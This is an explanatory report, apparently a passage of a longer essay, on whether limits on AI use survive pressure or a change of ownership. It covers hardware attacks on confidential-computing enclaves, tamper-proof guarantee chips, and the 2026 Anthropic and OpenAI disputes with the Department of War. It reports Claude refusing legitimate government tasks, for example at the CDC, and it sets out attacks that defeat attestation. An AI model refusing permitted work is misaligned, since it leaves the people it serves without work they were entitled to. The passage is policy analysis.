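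Physical attacks became cheaper and harder to notice. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) describes an attack that uses a small circuit board with $159 of parts. The attacker controls the server's software and needs only a few minutes with the hardware to install the board. On TDX, Intel's protection for virtual machines, the researchers copied a victim's protected memory without changing its attestation. They also got their own virtual machine to pass attestation as a trusted one.

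They showed the copying only in TDX's default mode, but the forgery also works in a stricter optional mode. The attack also works against AMD's equivalent protection, according to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026). TEE.fail had to slow down the server's memory, which might have revealed the attack, but DDRop leaves the memory at full speed.

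Some attacks don't need physical access, so physically securing the machine doesn't prevent them. XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes how someone who controls an AMD server's main software can read and change protected memory, or forge valid attestations. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes another software attack, which extracts from AMD's EPYC Milan processors the secret that attestation depends on.

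Attestation shows which software is running, but not which machine the user has reached. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden showing that an attacker with a compromised machine can silently redirect a connection meant for a legitimate server. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none stopped an attacker from relaying a genuine attestation. The problem affects Meta's Private Processing system for WhatsApp, among others.

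Manufacturers have responded mainly by helping users check who owns a machine. In July 2026, three Intel employees published a draft standard, *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026). It defines a signed statement that a particular machine belongs to a named owner, such as a cloud company. A user can then refuse to send data to a machine in someone's garage. AMD has a similar arrangement for cloud companies. Sakurai proposes a version for several manufacturers' chips, where an organisation signs the unique number of each of its processors. The extra check takes about five milliseconds, and the organisation can revoke a machine's certificate when it sells the machine.

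These certificates don't repair the chips. Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* reports that Intel will drop SGX, its older type of TEE, from later server processors and concentrate on TDX, but TEE.fail and DDRop broke both. In November, AMD announced chips with a layer of sensors that detects physical attacks and stops the chip from starting if someone removes the layer. The chips are for uses such as defence systems and industrial equipment, and are not the server processors attacked in TEE.fail. According to TechPowerUp's *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems*, AMD expects the first samples in the second half of 2027. Sakurai considers it unrealistic to wait for a robust hardware fix in 2026.

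An ownership certificate is also of little use if the owner is the adversary. Sakurai assumes that the attacker can't physically reach the machines of the organisation that issues the certificates. If that organisation sells one old server, it can revoke the server's certificate. But if someone buys the whole organisation, the buyer also gets the key that signs the certificates.

### Keeping the machine away from the operator

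TEEs are more useful when the operator doesn't have physical control of the hardware. Suppose the clinics have to run the voice model in an independent company's data centre, and the hospital releases the key only to processors it knows are there. An insurer that buys the clinics would take over their account but couldn't open the servers, so it would need help from someone at the data centre to use TEE.fail or DDRop.

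Chuang and colleagues recommend that users accept only processors in secure locations, and report that several blockchain projects have begun to introduce this kind of check. *Mind the Gap*, from the blockchain research organisation Flashbots, describes a protocol that combines evidence from the chip manufacturer with evidence from the data centre's operator. The Proof of Cloud Alliance goes further and keeps a shared register of processors and their locations. Its members may have to inspect a machine in person, and a majority must approve each new entry.

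An outside auditor could add protection by inspecting the servers without notice and checking who has had access to them. The auditor would also have to check how the servers were delivered, because De Meulemeester and colleagues warn that someone could install the device they describe during shipping. One inspection at launch would not be enough, since an insider could install the device in minutes the next day.

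This arrangement can stop a thief who steals a disk of encrypted weights, staff who want to change the program for convenience, and a new owner that is unwilling to bribe anyone or risk discovery. That may be enough for many businesses. The arrangement would not stop a government that can order the data centre to admit its technicians, although a data centre in another country would be harder to compel. Software attacks such as Mior remain a danger because an intruder or dishonest administrator could carry them out without touching the hardware.

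### Chips that would enforce rules

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), a report for the British research agency ARIA, proposes sealing an AI chip, all its memory and a second processor inside a tamper-proof enclosure. The second processor, called the guarantee processor, would sit between the AI chip and the outside world. It could provide evidence about what the chip is doing or block work that breaks a rule.

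The proposal is mainly about agreements between countries that don't trust each other, so many of its rules concern how much computing is done or where. The table gives four examples and what each would still allow.

| Rule | What the device would check | What an operator could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Location limit | Whether the chip is near a trusted landmark | Use it for anything in the permitted area |
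| Operating licence | Whether the licence is still valid | Change the purpose until the licence expires |
| Training limit | How much computing went into a model | Train or adapt models below the limit |
| Controlled deployment | Whether the weights are on an approved device with the required safeguards | Use the model in ways the safeguards don't detect |

Controlled deployment comes closest to purpose limitation. The weights would leave a device only in encrypted form, and only approved devices could decrypt them. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a country with a leading AI model could let a second country run the model on chips within its own borders. The second country would have permanent, private use of the model, but could not copy it, change it or remove its safeguards. The enclosure would have to withstand a government that has the chips in its own buildings and as much time as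 it likes.

If someone tampered with the enclosure, the device would erase its secrets, including the key it uses to sign statements. It could also destroy the AI chip by blowing many microscopic fuses. Because the memory would be inside the enclosure, an attacker could no longer simply place a device between the processor and its memory, as in the TEE.fail and DDRop attacks. Everyone involved would also have to trust the factories and supply chain, since a hidden flaw in the guarantee processor could defeat the whole system.

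How well the rules hold would depend on who can change them. Petrie and colleagues leave this open, with options ranging from the chip's owner alone to a group of countries that must agree. If the owner controls the rules, a new owner can change them. To keep chips up to date, the guarantee processor could disable any chip that doesn't receive an update at fixed intervals, such as every three months. This would prevent an operator from keeping an old, vulnerable version, but whoever issues the updates could also use them to introduce a new purpose, or withhold them until the chips stop working.

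Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of the proposal is feasible, but say that researchers must first solve several technical problems and that early versions may be less secure. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) considers both new chips with the protection built in and additions to existing chips. Companies already sell confidential computing products, including Nvidia's for GPUs, which encrypt data and provide attestation. In April 2025, Petrie and colleagues reported that the GPU versions did not yet support work spread across several GPUs, though Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would. These products lack the sealed enclosure that the proposal needs to resist a determined owner.

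Even a finished device would restrict only some AI systems. Petrie and colleagues expect such chips to govern only the most advanced AI, and a small voice model or hiring tool can run on an ordinary computer that has no guarantee processor.

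## Do restrictions run by an AI company survive pressure or a change of control?

Sealed chips are meant for operators that have their own copy of a model. A provider can instead offer hosted access, which keeps the weights on its own machines. It can then run each request and reply through a classifier, a program that sorts text into permitted and forbidden kinds. It can also refuse requests, keep records, change the rules or close an account.

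Customers who don't have a model's weights cannot fine-tune away its restrictions, but the provider can lift them at any time. Whether the restrictions last therefore depends on what might make the provider lift them.

### What licences and terms of use add

Most providers also restrict use through a licence or terms of use. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, doubt that these restrictions are enforceable under American law. A licence normally gives permission to use something the licensor owns, but copyright probably doesn't protect most weights or outputs. A company could sue for breach of contract instead, but some US courts will not enforce a contract that forbids copying material copyright doesn't protect. Laws against computer intrusion and bypassing copy protection offer limited help.

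If a customer posts a model's output online, a stranger who uses that output has not agreed to any terms. In the earlier hospital example, an insurer that got the voice model from a third party could also argue that it had not agreed to any terms.

As of 2024, Henderson and Lemley found that no developer had sought damages or a court order to enforce such terms, even though there were obvious test cases. Almost all licences for open image generators forbid sexual images of real people without their consent, but many people have used the models to make them. The San Francisco City Attorney sued website owners over this, but the developers did not. The only sanction developers had used was suspending accounts, which works only if they serve the model themselves.

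Some of these terms discourage honest research or protect companies from competition, so Henderson and Lemley would prefer legislators to decide which uses to forbid, rather than have courts simply enforce all the terms.

### OpenAI's agreement with the Department of War

On February 27, 2026, OpenAI agreed to provide its models for classified work at the US Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three uses the company will not support: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores.

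The models run only in the cloud, behind safety controls that OpenAI operates and can update. OpenAI does not supply versions without safety training or put its models on edge devices (computers in the field, such as those in a drone). Engineers and safety researchers with security clearance work with the department.

The ban on edge devices is the firmest of these limits because it doesn't require anyone to recognise a forbidden purpose. A drone that has lost its connection cannot use a model in a distant data centre. OpenAI argues that this rules out fully autonomous weapons, since they would need a model on the device. But a weapon with a working connection could in principle receive instructions from a remote model, and OpenAI has to rely on its other controls to prevent that.

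Classifiers can block requests that reveal their purpose, such as an instruction to compile files on a list of American protesters. They are less effective when someone has split a task into ordinary steps, such as summarising messages and matching names. They also can't determine how the department obtained its data, what another program does with an answer, or whether an official really considers a recommendation before approving it. Cleared staff may know more about the context, but OpenAI does not explain in its announcement how much they can see, or what happens if a classifier blocks an urgent request that the department considers lawful.

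The contract is more permissive than OpenAI's list suggests. It allows the department to use the system for "all lawful purposes", subject to certain limits. One limit is that the system may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. Where none of them requires human control, this clause doesn't forbid the system from directing those weapons independently.

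The government could change the law or its policies, but OpenAI says the contract refers to the rules as they exist today. The published text supports this most clearly on autonomous weapons, where it cites a department directive by its January 2023 date. Elsewhere it refers to "applicable law", and a court might have to decide whether that includes later changes.

On surveillance, Anthropic, a competitor negotiating with the department at the same time, argued that existing law was not written for what AI makes possible. A government may lawfully hold scattered facts about people that become intrusive only when a model combines them. OpenAI replied that the department considered mass domestic surveillance illegal and had no plans for it. On March 2, OpenAI and the department added a ban on deliberately monitoring Americans, including with personal data bought from companies. The department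 also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement to use OpenAI's services.

In an internal memo published by a news site, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the agreed safety layer "safety theater". OpenAI says its agreement has more protections than earlier ones, and that other companies had weakened their technical safeguards and relied mainly on usage policies. OpenAI also says it could end the contract if the department broke its terms, though it does not expect to have to.

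### The uses Anthropic refused

OpenAI's criticism of usage policies partly applies to Anthropic's arrangement with the department, which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). From March 2025, the department used Claude Gov, a version of Anthropic's Claude models for national security work, through other companies' platforms. Anthropic's contract terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but the company had no technical means of enforcing those terms and could not directly see how the department used the model.

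In autumn 2025, the department asked Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two prohibitions. In January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts.

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, which would exclude it from defence work, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that the company was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it.

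Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. In early March, Hegseth formally designated the company a risk under two laws, and the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

### Two arguments about reliability

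The government's first argument was that by adding its own prohibitions, a supplier gains a veto over military operations that nobody elected it to exercise. Congress and the courts already limit what the military may do, and elected leaders answer for its decisions.

The department also needs software that works when a commander uses it. Anthropic trains some of Claude's restrictions into the model, partly through general principles about avoiding harm. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the majority notes that such restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from performing tasks for government users. Even a refusal that would be a minor annoyance in an office could endanger soldiers who had planned to rely on the system.

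Two incidents made the department more worried. According to Under Secretary Emil Michael, Anthropic said in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time to request an exception to one of its prohibitions. Later, an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that media accounts in the court record linked the executive's questioning to the January operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael wrote that the questioning made him doubt whether Anthropic would let its software keep working.

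Anthropic, for its part, did not believe Claude was reliable enough to carry out lethal autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake could do, and it feared that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its users intended. Amodei accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. He said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation, and he repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

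The company also disputed the incidents. The best-documented refusals happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial model instead of Claude Gov, and Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem. Before the designation, Amodei told the department that Anthropic had no objection to Claude's use in the operation abroad.

The two arguments are compatible, because a model can be too unreliable to choose targets by itself and also too quick to refuse legitimate work. The practical disagreement was over who should decide when the model was ready.

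### Two laws and two rulings

Because Hegseth had used two laws, Anthropic had to sue in two courts. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco suspended the government's measures in March, but the appeals court in Washington declined in April to suspend the other designation. The appeals court weighed one company's financial losses against judicial interference with military technology during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

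On August 27, Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. The law at issue concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. She found that the law covers hidden attacks, and that a supplier doesn't become an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms. She also found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism without first giving it a proper chance to respond.

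Lin saw the government's conduct as hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. The day after the designation, Michael emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal, and in April officials discussed working with the company on its new Mythos model. Lin stressed, though, that the department was still free to choose another supplier.

The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result on September 25, by two votes to one, under a 2018 law with a broader definition. That law covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product so as to deny its function, among other things. The majority held that the definition requires no bad motive, so a company that trains a model to refuse certain tasks can fall under it even if its reasons are admirable.

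The majority also disagreed with Lin about the government's motive, finding that the department excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on regulating AI. It wrote that the president and the secretary of war must decide "how best to balance the competing risks" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The judges also accepted that Hegseth could break with Anthropic completely rather than examine every contractor's use of Claude.

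Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She interpreted "manipulate" in light of the more sinister words around it, such as "sabotage", and concluded that the law covers deliberate deception, not a supplier openly enforcing its terms. Bot Mutiny reports that she warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

The ruling discourages effective restrictions, because the better a provider's controls work against the department's wishes, the more easily they fit the majority's definition of a supply-chain risk. The law doesn't require the department to exclude every such provider, but it lets the department put strong pressure on them.

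The two rulings are compatible because they concern different laws, and the D.C. Circuit did not dispute Lin's reading of the narrower one. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear its case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the panel for relying on a dictionary when Congress had explained which threats it had in mind. Morse (2026), writing on November 20 in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to take the case because it had reversed three major rulings that had favoured the executive since 2018.

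### Can a provider stop a model it has already installed?

The court papers strongly suggest that Anthropic could not disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation, contrary to the warning in Michael's memorandum of March 2. If it could, a provider would be able to enforce its limits even inside a customer's closed network.

Anthropic's head of public sector work testified that the company cannot access, change or shut down a model after deployment on the department's systems. It also cannot read the department's prompts. Claude Gov has a monitoring tool that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic cannot see the scores, and the tool cannot block anything. To change the model's behaviour, Anthropic has to train a new model, which the department and its cloud companies test before approving. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company told the appeals court in April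 that it had no "kill switch".

This evidence comes from Anthropic, which had a strong incentive to play down its control, but the government offered nothing to contradict it. In a March 17 declaration, Michael repeated his warning about interference during operations, but he dropped it in another declaration a week later. The government's lawyers eventually wrote that real-time access was not the department's "true concern" and argued instead that Anthropic might supply a future version with hidden changes.

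Judge Lin considered this risk hypothetical, because the department tests each version and decides whether to install it. She also noted that many other software suppliers could try to hide something in an update. The D.C. Circuit's majority gave the concern more weight, reasoning that the department can't use an old model forever and that Anthropic shapes the behaviour of each new one.

The two companies' arrangements with the department therefore give them very different powers.

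| | OpenAI's agreement | Anthropic's arrangement for Claude Gov |
|---|---|---|
| Controls during use | OpenAI runs and updates them | Anthropic cannot change them |
| Knowledge of use | OpenAI says it can verify that the department respects its limits | Anthropic cannot read prompts or risk scores |
| Changes to a deployed model | OpenAI keeps control of the safety controls around it | Anthropic can only offer a new model for approval |
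| Permitted uses | All lawful purposes, with listed limits | Contract prohibited two uses that the department wanted left to the law |

The department accepted OpenAI's arrangement on the day it broke with Anthropic, yet that arrangement should have worried it more if its main fear had been a supplier that could interrupt its work. The contract terms, and perhaps Anthropic's public criticism, explain why the department treated the two companies differently better than the technology does.

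The facts that reassure a customer also mean that the provider keeps little control after installation. If the department had used its copy of Claude Gov for mass surveillance, Anthropic would probably have learned of it only from a contractor, a journalist or a whistleblower. Anthropic would have had to rely on whatever refusals it had trained into the model. It could also have withheld the next version, which would have more effect as the installed one became outdated.

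Anthropic did not give up its two prohibitions, so in one sense they survived the pressure. But Hegseth had told the company that the department had many other suppliers. The prohibitions kept the department from using Claude for these purposes, at least under contract, but they did not determine whether it could use another model. Anthropic also estimated that the full set of measures taken over its refusal could cost it between half and all of its revenue from defence-related customers, and several billion dollars in 2026.

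### When the provider changes its own limits

A provider can also change its limits without a new owner or a legal order, as Anthropic has done. By January 2026, it had given the department's suppliers a usage policy with fewer restrictions than its commercial one. The policy allowed offensive cyber operations, analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection. Anthropic then agreed during the negotiations to drop most of the remaining restrictions.

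There were good reasons for some of this, because a rule written for the public can block legitimate work by a specialised agency, as the refusals at the Centers for Disease Control showed. But an important customer negotiated away limits that applied to everyone else. People who rely on a provider's policy for protection usually have no part in such negotiations.

OpenAI changed its agreement in the other direction, adding the surveillance language within days of signing. In both cases, the people who wrote the limits could rewrite them quickly. This is useful for correcting mistakes, but it is a weakness if the system's purpose has to stay fixed for decades.

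After a sale, a new owner would make these decisions and could relax a filter without having to bypass any security. Existing customer contracts might still bind the company, but the people a restriction protects are often not customers and may have no contract to enforce. Attestation could reveal that the provider had changed its software, but this would help only if someone outside the company checked it and had the power to object.

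Insolvency could at first end every use of the system, good or bad, because the service stops if nobody pays for the servers. But the weights may be among the company's most valuable assets, and whoever has to repay its creditors would have a reason to sell them to the highest bidder. The company could promise in advance to delete the weights, but creditors would have the most reason to contest that promise during insolvency, when outsiders would most need it to be kept.

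A government can also compel a company without taking control of it. Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic serve a customer on terms it had refused. He chose the designation instead, so the dispute did not test whether the act gives the government that power over a model's restrictions.

In June 2026, the US government used export controls to restrict access to Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models. According to the digital rights group EFF, which supported Anthropic in court, the order barred foreign nationals from using them, and Anthropic complied by shutting them down altogether. The Washington Examiner's *How Anthropic lost a battle but could win the war* calls the order legally dubious because it used export powers to stop Americans from using an American model at home.

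Anthropic could carry out that order easily because it hosted the model and could cut off users everywhere. It could not have done the same to a copy in a customer's closed network. Such a copy would also keep its trained refusals even if a new owner or government made Anthropic remove them from later versions, unless the customer had access to the weights and fine-tuned the refusals away.
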